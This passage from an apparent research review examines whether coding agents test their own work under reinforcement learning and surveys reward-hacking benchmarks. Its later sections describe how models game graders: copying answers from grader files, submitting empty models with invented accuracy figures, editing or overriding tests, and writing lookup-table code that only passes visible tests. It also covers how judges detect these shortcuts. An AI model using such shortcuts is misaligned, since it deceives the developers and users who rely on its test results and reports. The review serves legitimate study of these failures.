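A shortage of turns is another plausible cause, since the average attempt in the GRPO run came close to the turn limit. In the run with hints alone, attempts were about four turns shorter on average, but tests fell by almost the same proportion. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because many of those attempts may still have hit the limit.

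Repeating tasks may also have reduced testing. By the second pass, the model had trained on every task once, and it may have remembered enough about some of them to submit a patch without testing it. Checking rose in *CodeMidas*, but the evaluated checkpoints stop at step 70. If a batch of 32 means 32 tasks, the model had seen at most 2,240 of its 5,545 tasks by then, and probably few of them more than once. The model in *LEGO-RL* went through its tasks three times and still ended up running the test suite in more of its attempts. So repetition doesn't always reduce testing, though it may have done so for the smaller model.

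### A tool that runs the tests for the agent

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* mainly describes HarnessAdapt-RL, a method that changes the agent's harness during training. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the agent's recent attempts, looks for recurring problems and writes new tools or automatic messages. At the start of the second pass, GPT-5.6 Sol found that the agent was skipping tests despite having a testing tool and reminders, so it changed the tool that prepares the final patch to also run some of the project's existing tests.

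The tool chooses which tests to run by scoring each test file. A test file gets three points for each changed file whose name it matches, one point for each match between parent directories, and two points for each changed function or class that it mentions. The tool ignores test files that the agent has edited, so the agent can't make this check easier by rewriting a test. It then runs up to two of the highest-scoring files within 25 seconds and returns the results. A separate message points out any failures and suggests what to do next, but the agent can still submit a patch that fails.

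For the login bug, this tool would probably run the existing login tests, which passed even before the repair. The paper therefore describes these tests as partial evidence, and the agent can still run its own.

The paper compared the old and new harnesses on the same 46 tasks, with 184 attempts per harness. The new harness raised the pass rate by 6.3% and the share of attempts usable for training by 7.4%, both in relative terms. If the old pass rate were 40%, a 6.3% increase would mean only about five more successful attempts. The new harness also included other changes, such as the new messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the automatic tests.

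A later proposal added an instruction for the agent to run another test itself whenever the automatic selection had produced no evidence. The pass rate fell by 2.3%, and the method rejected the change. A difference this small could easily be noise. Still, asking for more checks can use up an agent's turns without helping it pass.

The final comparison is more informative because it covers 1,442 benchmark tasks. HarnessAdapt-RL and the run whose tests fell by 57% shared the same first pass. After that, the only difference was that HarnessAdapt-RL's harness kept changing. HarnessAdapt-RL finished at 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and the run with the fixed harness finished at 55.4%. Across three benchmarks, HarnessAdapt-RL's advantage was 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.3. The interval reflects variation between tasks but not between training runs, because each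 method was trained only once. The second pass also added a tool for restoring files and revised the reminders about remaining turns, so the automatic tests may account for only part of the gain.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the harness rather than the model. Without any of the added tools and messages, the same trained model scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 52.2% for the model trained with hints and the original harness. The published test counts don't include HarnessAdapt-RL, so it is unknown whether its agent went back to running its own tests. The agent may have continued to run fewer of them, with the automatic tests making up for the loss.

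### Why the counts can move in opposite directions

Whether an agent appears to check its work more or less as training proceeds can depend on the measure, as an invented example shows. Early in training, an agent edits the login code and runs a test, which fails. It edits the code and reruns the test twice more, and the test passes on the third run. Late in training, the agent gets the edit right at the first attempt, runs the login test once, tries a null password with a separate command and submits. The number of test executions has fallen from three to two, but the number of distinct verification commands after the last edit has risen from one to two.

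The same agent could therefore show both trends, even if both counts are correct. The share of attempts that run the test suite at least once could still stay at 100%. The training runs also differed in most other respects, especially in how much room they gave the agent.

| Training run | Measure | Early | Late | Maximum length of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, MiMo-V2.5 | distinct verification commands after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 | 500 turns, about 516,000 response tokens |
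| Du and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | attempts that run the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% | about 200,000 tokens |
| *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Qwen3.5-9B | test executions per attempt | 2.87 | 1.58 | 60 turns, about 65,500 tokens |

Checking rose in the two runs that allowed many turns and fell in the one that allowed few. This is consistent with scarce turns discouraging checking, but the run with few turns also used a 9-billion-parameter model, which has far fewer total parameters than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A weaker model may gain less from a failed test because it less often knows how to fix the problem.

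The tasks also differed. Ye and colleagues removed the existing tests for each feature, so their agent had to devise its own checks, and it earned its reward by restoring the full behaviour, as measured by hidden tests. The 9-billion-parameter model repaired faults in projects with existing test files that its tools could find and run. It may have learned little from rerunning those files after the first few attempts, especially if they had also passed before the repair.

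The harness affects both behaviour and measurement. Du and colleagues started from the same model in each harness, but attempts grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens under OpenHands and only from 41,000 to 51,000 under Claude Code. Such differences in length would change the number of checks per attempt even if the agent's tendency to check its work stayed the same.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

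The easiest next step, which requires no new training, is to apply all three measures to the same saved logs. Researchers could then see whether distinct commands after the last edit rose in the 9-billion-parameter model while its total test runs fell. If so, much of the disagreement would come from differences between the measures. If both fell, the training runs would have produced different habits.

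The next step would be to run the 9-billion-parameter model from before and after training on the same unseen tasks, with limits of 60 and 150 turns. Using unseen tasks would rule out memory of particular repairs. If the trained version tested less than the original only at the 60-turn limit, it would have learned to save turns when they were scarce. If it also tested less at 150, it would have kept the habit even when it had more turns available for checking.

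Finding out what produced the habit would take new training runs. The most direct comparison would be to train the same model on the same tasks in the same harness, changing only the turn limit, and repeat each condition several times with different random seeds. A second pair of conditions could keep the turn limit fixed and change the model's size. Counting tests separately for tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails would show whether it was dropping checks it no longer needed or checks whose results it couldn't use.

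Du and colleagues trained only once in each harness because of the cost, and an average attempt in their OpenHands run took about 15 minutes. Smaller models and shorter attempts would make repeated runs cheaper, but the only recorded decline in checking occurred under those conditions.

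## Whether the checks agents run improve their results

In the simple model described earlier, outcome rewards strengthen checking only if checks make an attempt more likely to pass. Logs from trained agents record what an agent checked and whether its patch passed, so researchers can look for that effect without training a model. Simple comparisons of these logs produce contradictory results, and the best evidence comes from an experiment that changed how much the agents tested.

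### How often six models write tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of these, six models each attempted the benchmark's 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The harness's prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the agent decide whether and how to test. In the other 2,000, four of the models attempted the same tasks again with altered prompts.

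The researchers searched the logs for new Python test files. The last two columns below follow from their counts of solved and unsolved tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Attempts that write a test file | Solved, with a test file | Solved, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 75.0% (9 of 12) | 71.7% |
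| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 63.3% | 66.7% (8 of 12) |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 61.3% | 42.9% (3 of 7) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 62.7% | 39.7% (23 of 58) |

Writing test files does not appear to help when different models are compared. GPT-5.2 hardly ever writes one and solves nearly as many tasks as the leading model, while the three models that write them most often solve the fewest tasks. But test files do seem to help when attempts by the same model are compared, especially for DeepSeek, whose attempts with a test file had a success rate 23 percentage points higher than those without one.

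GPT-5.2 may also check its work more often than the 2.4% figure suggests. The search missed runs of the project's existing tests and short checks typed into the command line, so a model could test every patch in these ways and still appear to write no tests.

Agents ran their new tests more often on the tasks they failed. In attempts where they wrote test files, agents averaged 6.45 test runs on unsolved tasks and 4.82 on solved ones. For MiniMax M2, the averages were 9.67 and 7.14.

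### What the tests contain

In the login example, an agent could write a script that submits an empty password and prints the response. It could also write an assertion, which stops the script with an error unless the response is a refusal. Chen and colleagues examined the test files of five models, leaving out GPT-5.2 because it wrote too few. They counted 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, or about five prints for every assertion.

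A print statement checks the code only if the agent reads the value and knows what it should have been. A script that only prints values ends normally even if the output shows that the code accepted an empty password. About a fifth of the runs of new test files ended with an error code, for both solved and unsolved tasks, and some of those errors came from the environment or from other commands in the same action. The logs therefore contain many informal experiments whose results only the agent could interpret.

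Depending on the model, 51.5% to 59.7% of assertions checked for one exact value. This makes a test sensitive to errors, but an agent that expects the wrong value can write a test that passes only on wrong code.

### Hard tasks and failed starts

Agents probably run more tests on tasks they fail because they test more when a task is hard. This can make a helpful check look harmful when attempts with a check are compared to attempts without one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. A check raises its chance of passing from 85% to 95% on an easy task and from 25% to 35% on a hard one. The agent checks its work on 20 of the easy tasks and 80 of the hard ones. On average, 47 of the 100 attempts with a check pass, compared with 73 of the 100 without one. The check appears to lower the pass rate by 26 points, even though it raises the chance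 of passing by 10 points on every task.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a reversal of this kind in the length of attempts. They studied 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed attempts were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful attempts averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. An agent's failed attempts are longer partly because it fails on tasks that take many steps anyway.

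Comparing agents on the same task controls for the task's difficulty but not for differences in the agents' ability. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.50 across the 19 agents), but better models may simply do both. The highest-scoring agent solved 79.2% of tasks and spent 39.3% of its steps on validation, while the second-highest solved 78.5% and spent 0.1%.

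A different bias makes checking look more useful than it is. An agent has little to test until it has working code, so attempts that go wrong early contain few checks. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe an agent built on the older model GPT-4 that found the right file for a one-line repair, made 28 syntax errors while editing it and never ran the project's tests. Running them would have confirmed that the code was broken, but the agent was already failing for other reasons. This bias could also explain some of the 4.2-point association that Ye and colleagues found.

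### Telling agents to test more or less

Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing the instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts. Each model received its new instruction on all 500 tasks, so neither a task's difficulty nor a bad start could affect which attempts received it, though both can affect whether an agent chooses to test on its own.

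| Model | New instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Tasks solved | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write none | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write none | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

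None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant. The clearest result is from GPT-5.2, which started writing test files on 466 tasks. The number it solved stayed at 359, with 27 tasks gained and 27 lost. The tests may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but each task was attempted only once per condition, so these changes could be due to chance. Even among tasks where it wrote tests in both conditions, Gemini gained 9 and lost 10.

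The DeepSeek results show how misleading the original correlation was. The model had first solved only 23 of the 58 tasks for which it wrote no test file. On its second attempt at those tasks it solved 33, though it again wrote no test file on 54 of them. The tasks were evidently easier than the first result suggested, and many of the first attempts had probably failed for reasons unrelated to the missing tests. Across all 500 tasks, discouraging tests lowered DeepSeek's score by 1.8 points, far less than the 23-point gap in its original logs.

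These results don't show that test files are useless. Kimi followed the instruction on only about two thirds of tasks, which dilutes any effect. If the instruction mattered only because it stopped Kimi from writing test files, dividing the 2.6-point loss by 0.68 gives a loss of about 4 points on the tasks where it complied, with an interval from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2. A 4-point benefit from writing test files would be worth having, but this experiment was too small to detect it reliably.

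The instruction may also have affected other behaviour. The prompt that discouraged tests left out the original advice about edge cases. Agents in every condition could still run existing tests or check their code on the command line, so the experiment measures only what new test files add to these other checks. Some of the original runs also used a different version of the harness or a different route to the model, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the prompts alone.

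The effect on token use and model calls was much clearer. Kimi used about half as many input tokens and made 35% fewer model calls when told not to write tests, while GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output tokens when told to write them. In a training run with a tight limit on turns or tokens, reductions as large as Kimi's could matter more to the final reward than a few points of accuracy.

### Between running a test and fixing the code

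Writing a test file helps only if the agent runs it, the result reveals an error, and the agent then makes the right change. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a case where outdated project instructions led agents to use a test command that appeared to succeed but ran no tests, so a log that counts commands would wrongly record it as testing.

Agents can also run a real test without using the result. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran one test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently each time to find the cause of two errors. Those reruns may have been reasonable. In other attempts, agents kept rerunning the same tests without changing the patch, even though they already had a clear result. A check that leads to no code changes can still be worthwhile if the code is already right,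 so we can't judge such a check from a log unless the log shows whether anything needed fixing.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the results of agents' own tests predict the results of hidden tests. Ten agents built software features in stages, each adding to its own earlier code, and received no feedback from the hidden tests between stages. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test of its own work passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages where the agent's last test failed. Among agents at the same stage of the same task, the gap narrowed to 5 points (52.9% and 47.9%).

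Test coverage was linked to a larger difference. When an agent's checks covered every requirement in the specification, 50.4% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 38.5% when they covered only some, again comparing agents at the same stage. More capable agents may write both better code and more thorough tests, so this doesn't prove that thorough tests caused the higher pass rate.

Even thorough tests can repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the task. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where the agent had tested every requirement and its last test had passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code violated. Mehtiyev and Assunção found something similar in 12 small repairs that none of their 19 agents got right. The best agents usually edited the right file but fixed a symptom of the bug,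 and their own tests confirmed that the symptom was gone.

When a final test did fail, agents rarely investigated whether the failure mattered. They dismissed it as unrelated or already present in 321 of the 367 stages that ended this way. They ran the same test on the code from the start of the stage, which would have shown whether the failure was old, in only 23 of those 321. A failing test does little to help an agent that usually guesses why it failed. Some dismissals may still have been correct, since the published pass rate implies that at least 120 of the 321 stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

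After failing a stage, agents never noticed the error they had left there in 94.9% of cases. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. In the earlier model's terms, this looks like a low d and a fairly high r, although the errors agents notice are probably easier to fix than the ones they miss.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents accurate reports of failures they might otherwise have missed. Twelve models worked on 61 tasks whose requirements arrived gradually, with or without these reports. The reports raised the average success rate from 51.6% to 64.1%. This suggests that reliable information about errors can help much more than the new test files an agent writes itself, but agents given reports also got up to two extra rounds of work per stage, which may account for some of the gain.

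The reports helped the strongest and weakest models least. GPT-6 Astra rose from 68.9% to 72.1%, perhaps because it had fewer errors left that it could fix. Tencent's weaker model Hy3 rose by about the same amount, from 32.8% to 36.1%, despite receiving far more reports per task. Across all models, only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two revisions, so agents that are told about an error often still can't fix everything.

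### Agents that stop too soon

A final check also has to show the agent whether to keep working. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, most with a 90-minute limit. They scored each task from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and counted it as solved at 0.95. The public checks cover file formats and a few simple examples, but most of the credit depends on hidden cases with complications such as renamed fields or missing values.

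In 124 of the failed runs, the agent stopped on its own. Li and colleagues call 14 of these runs *false finishes* because the agent had scored at least 0.75. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at 0.92 on a task to speed up a database while keeping its results correct. An outcome reward that required 0.95 would give this attempt zero, the same as an attempt in which the agent did nothing.

The 124 runs exclude agents that stopped after solving the task, so 14 in 124 is not the chance that an agent's decision to stop is wrong. Seven of the 14 false finishes came from one task, in which different models answered a long series of legal questions and stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. The problem may be partly specific to that task. Li and colleagues attribute the early stops to weak self-verification, and liken them to the premature endings and missed final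 checks reported for the shorter tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They didn't test whether another round of checks would have found the remaining errors.

Running out of time was much more common, accounting for 79% of failed runs. Those runs had average rewards of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model, so many of these agents had too much work left for a final check to prevent failure.

### Habits of unknown origin

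Nearly all of this evidence comes from finished models. Their developers may have combined demonstrations, several kinds of reinforcement learning and instructions about testing, and the logs don't show which of these led Kimi to write test files almost every time or GPT-5.2 to almost never write them. They also don't show how much tests helped earlier in training, when the models made more errors.

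The earlier formula suggests that a final reward would now change either habit only slowly. Its factor p(1 − p) is about 0.023 both for a model that writes test files in 97.6% of attempts and for one that writes them in 2.4%. If test files raised the pass rate by 4 points, the pressure to write them would be less than a tenth of what it would be for a model that wrote them half the time. Two models could therefore keep opposite habits from earlier training through a long period of outcome-based reinforcement learning, as long as test files had little effect on whether they passed.

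## Benchmarks that offer agents a shortcut

Researchers can learn little about cheating from logs of ordinary tasks, because they usually don't know whether a shortcut was available. Benchmark designers can instead give an agent a task with an easy, illegitimate way to pass, then count how often the agent uses it. For the login bug, they might leave the grading tests in a folder the agent can edit, or leave the expected answers in a file not mentioned in the instructions. The designs differ mainly in whether the task has an honest solution and how researchers identify a dishonest one.

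### Shortcuts in multi-step data work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all released in 2025 or earlier. Its four families of tasks involve processing data to train a simple model, finding faults in service logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. In some runs the agent attempted a single step, and in others it worked through a chain of up to seven tasks, with later tasks depending on earlier results.

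Every task had an honest solution. The agent had a command line, a Python interpreter, 15 minutes, and no instructions about cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputed the answers, using hidden data for the later steps. A second program searched the agent's log for shortcuts, so a run could be marked both correct and dishonest. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand and found three false alarms and no missed shortcuts.

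In one task, agents had to find the request identifiers that matched certain criteria in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found the identifiers in an index file meant for the grader and copied them out in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

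| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with a shortcut, standard tasks | Runs with a shortcut, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
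| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Skipping required steps or faking their results was the most common shortcut, at 31% of the total. Taking answers from files outside the task made up 24%, and tampering with the evaluation made up 19%. In the remaining quarter or so, agents exploited loose format checks, wrote code for the visible cases only, or tried to stall the grader. The largest category includes both skipped verification steps and wholly forged results, so the benchmark has no separate rate for skipped checks.

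Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two tasks and much more common in chains of five. In every family, the fifth step is the first graded on data the agent can't see, so it is the first whose result the agent can't fully check. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they can no longer check their own work. This is plausible, but the fifth step also differs from the earlier ones in content, and a longer chain gives an agent more chances to take a shortcut. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

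### How much the DeepSeek comparison isolates

The benchmark's most direct evidence about training comes from two models that share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). These intervals are consistent with about two shortcuts for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, in roughly 275 scored runs each, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

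The breakdown by task family is harder to accept. It gives V3 a shortcut rate of 0.4% to 0.8% in every family, but the sample description implies only about 70 scored runs per family, so even one shortcut would be a rate of about 1.4%. Thaman also cites the agreement between the four families as support for the gap, but that argument needs checking against the raw logs.

A larger problem is that the models differ in all their training after pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. V3 did receive this fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. R1-Zero may take more shortcuts because reinforcement learning taught it to pursue results by any route, or because it never learned the restraint that fine-tuning teaches. V3 also went through reinforcement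 learning after its fine-tuning, according to DeepSeek's technical report on the model.

The comparison is also only indirect evidence about the training of coding agents. R1-Zero learned from problems it solved in text, so any tendency to take shortcuts would have had to carry over to files and command lines. Thaman calls the comparison observational and claims only an association. The 13 models did not include DeepSeek-R1, which combined supervised stages with reinforcement learning on the same base model. Testing it might have helped to separate the two explanations.

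Thaman finds the same pattern at other companies, where models that rely more heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning take more shortcuts. OpenAI's rates range from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. But the DeepSeek models are the only pair whose training documentation Thaman could verify. In the Anthropic comparison, the rate is 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.0% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Thaman classifies as trained partly with reinforcement learning. If that classification is right, reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a high rate, and what else the developer did matters a great deal.

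### Harder tasks and stronger graders

The hard versions of the tasks have two to ten times as much data, plus decoys and tighter limits on time and memory. According to Thaman, they offer the same shortcuts as the standard versions. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions, and all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be significant individually, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be noise.

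This fits the earlier argument that hard tasks are the most vulnerable to shortcuts. But the benchmark involved no training, so it shows only how already trained models respond to difficulty.

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit. On average across models, the original set-up had a shortcut rate of 6.5%. (The standard rates in the table average 4.6%, so the two figures probably cover different sets of runs.) Four changes each lowered the rate when made alone. Moving the grader out of reach and making it reject malformed output lowered it to 3.8%, removing unnecessary files to 4.1%, verifying each step to 4.4%, and randomising file names and intermediate values to 5.2%. All four together lowered it to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

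These changes mostly removed opportunities to cheat, such as files from which an agent could copy answers, and the models may have been just as willing to cheat as before. Removing the opportunities may be enough for a developer training an agent, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen a shortcut that never works.

### Tests that contradict the task

Thaman's benchmark depends on someone's judgment of which actions count as shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by making honest success impossible. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. For the login bug, the description would call for refusing an empty password, but a test would pass only if the login accepted one. Any patch that passes must violate the description, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

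One kind of alteration changed a single expected value, and the other kept the original test and added a second that required a different result for the same input. For tasks drawn from SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any alteration that either the original repair or an empty patch could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests but were instructed not to change them, and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong.

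GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. Developers have since reported impossible-task results for newer models, but the methods these models used remain instructive. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote special cases, counted how often a function had run so that it could return different answers, and redefined equality. In one Django task, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, which satisfied two incompatible tests at once.

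Not all of this was deceptive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly repaired a bug in a machine-learning library and confirmed the repair with its own script. It then ran the official tests, recognised that one of them was wrong, and reversed that test's requirement, despite being told to leave the tests alone. It disclosed the change in its final summary. A single cheating rate would not show that the agent had also checked its repair and reported truthfully.

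The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often agents cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% when told to stop and report flawed tests. The strictest prompt lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. Giving the agent a way to end the task and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of what the benchmark counts as cheating may therefore come from agents that see no acceptable way to give up.

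Contradictory instructions can also cause honest confusion. In a task to replace outdated option names in database code, Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the right fix. After a test failed, it changed the code to prefer the old names and justified this as backward compatibility. A programmer might misread the task in the same way, although the description clearly asked for the opposite.

### Detecting shortcuts automatically

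A developer who wants to penalise shortcuts during training needs a way to detect them in ordinary tasks, where most passes are legitimate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on 154 difficult programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, its own solution, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all four. The researchers held back up to ten test cases per problem, recorded changes to the test files, and asked language models to judge whether each solution was legitimate.

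Clear reward hacking was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 wrote the expected answers into its code in 0.7% of attempts, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro altered a test file in 0.7%. Claude Code also produced what the researchers call heuristic solutions in 20.7% of attempts. One of these searched every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones, on the assumption that the answer to most large test cases was 0.

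Hidden tests were surprisingly poor at detecting reward hacks. Across the three agents, nine attempts on these problems passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Only two of these were reward hacks. Three were heuristic solutions, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The hidden tests also missed three of the five reward hacks. Two of those three had failed the visible tests as well, and in the third, Gemini altered a test file but its solution passed every test.

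Gabor and colleagues found that model judges were much more effective in clear cases, and that adding hidden tests helped little. They gave the judge only the problem and the final solution, so it couldn't detect edits to test files, and they tracked those edits separately. The edit detector raised false alarms when Gemini deleted the test files after its solution had passed. This happened in 3.4% of attempts, probably because Gemini had learned to clean up files when it finished. The researchers systematically reviewed only flagged attempts, so they may have missed some reward hacks.

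Judges also do worse on larger projects. In *ImpossibleBench*, where every passing attempt was known to be a violation, they caught 86% to 89% of violations on short problems but 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

The other nine problems in EvilGenie had faulty tests. In one, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions is a correct answer, but the tests accept only one arbitrary pair for each input. On these nine problems, Codex hard-coded the expected answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. Nine problems are too few to give a precise rate, but the agents did this much more often than on the sound problems. Defective tests seem to lead to the same behaviour as deliberately impossible ones, and they can also occur in training tasks.

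### Skipped checks, altered checks and overfitted code

These benchmarks measure behaviours that would need different remedies in training. An agent might omit a check by fixing the login bug without ever trying a null password, or alter a check by rewriting a failing test so that it accepts the null. It might also leave the tests alone, run them after every edit and sincerely try to solve the problem, yet write code that works only for the cases they cover. Reviewers can find the omitted check in logs and the altered test by comparing files, but to find the overfitted code they need new tests or a close reading of the program.

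Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, concentrated on this last problem. They gave agents 30 tasks that involve building whole programs, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires, such as a database query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the groups. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

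Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test the share of hidden tests passed.

In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a hash table of about 2,900 lines, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answer for each known program. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the versions chose by visible score, so it kept the hash table and discarded the real compiler. Selection by a weak verifier caused this without any training.

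Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and never built the shared structure that would let the features work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these failures weren't deliberate but still count them in the gap. Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only part of the variation.

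The gap between visible and hidden test scores also includes ordinary difficulty, because combining features is harder than handling them one by one. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nobody had developed it against SpecBench's tests, so it couldn't have overfitted to them. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its own development tests had never covered. A small gap also doesn't show that a program works, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

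This helps explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but generally higher cheating rates in ImpossibleBench. A stronger model is better at building a program whose features work together, which narrows the gap. It is also better at finding ways to pass tests that can't be passed without cheating.

Showing the agent tests that combine features didn't reliably narrow the gap, which fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. More informative checks seem to help only when the agent can act on the information, as with the failure reports in the previous section.

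### What agents built when they could run the grading tests

Even accurate tests can draw an agent away from the task. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot CLI to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, three times in each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In one condition, the agent had no access to the 222 grading tests. In the other two, it could run the tests and see which failed, but couldn't read their code. The prompt in one of these two conditions described the tests as an aid rather than the goal, and the prompt in the other left out that warning.

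Without the tests, all six runs produced real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. The agents had written their own tests, but these didn't cover clicks and key presses, which triggered most of the libraries' behaviour. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided its existing tests were enough.

When the agent had access to the tests, it passed at least 221 of them in 11 of 12 runs. In the other run, it never ran the tests and passed 161. But the tests could only operate a demonstration page, not the library itself, and in seven of the 12 runs the agent put some or all of the required behaviour directly into that page, leaving the corresponding parts of the library missing or unused.

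To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the delivered libraries by replacing their central functions with ones that did nothing. Disabling the 12 parts they had identified as unused changed no test results. When they disabled three parts that the demonstration pages did use, between 7 and 15 tests failed each time.

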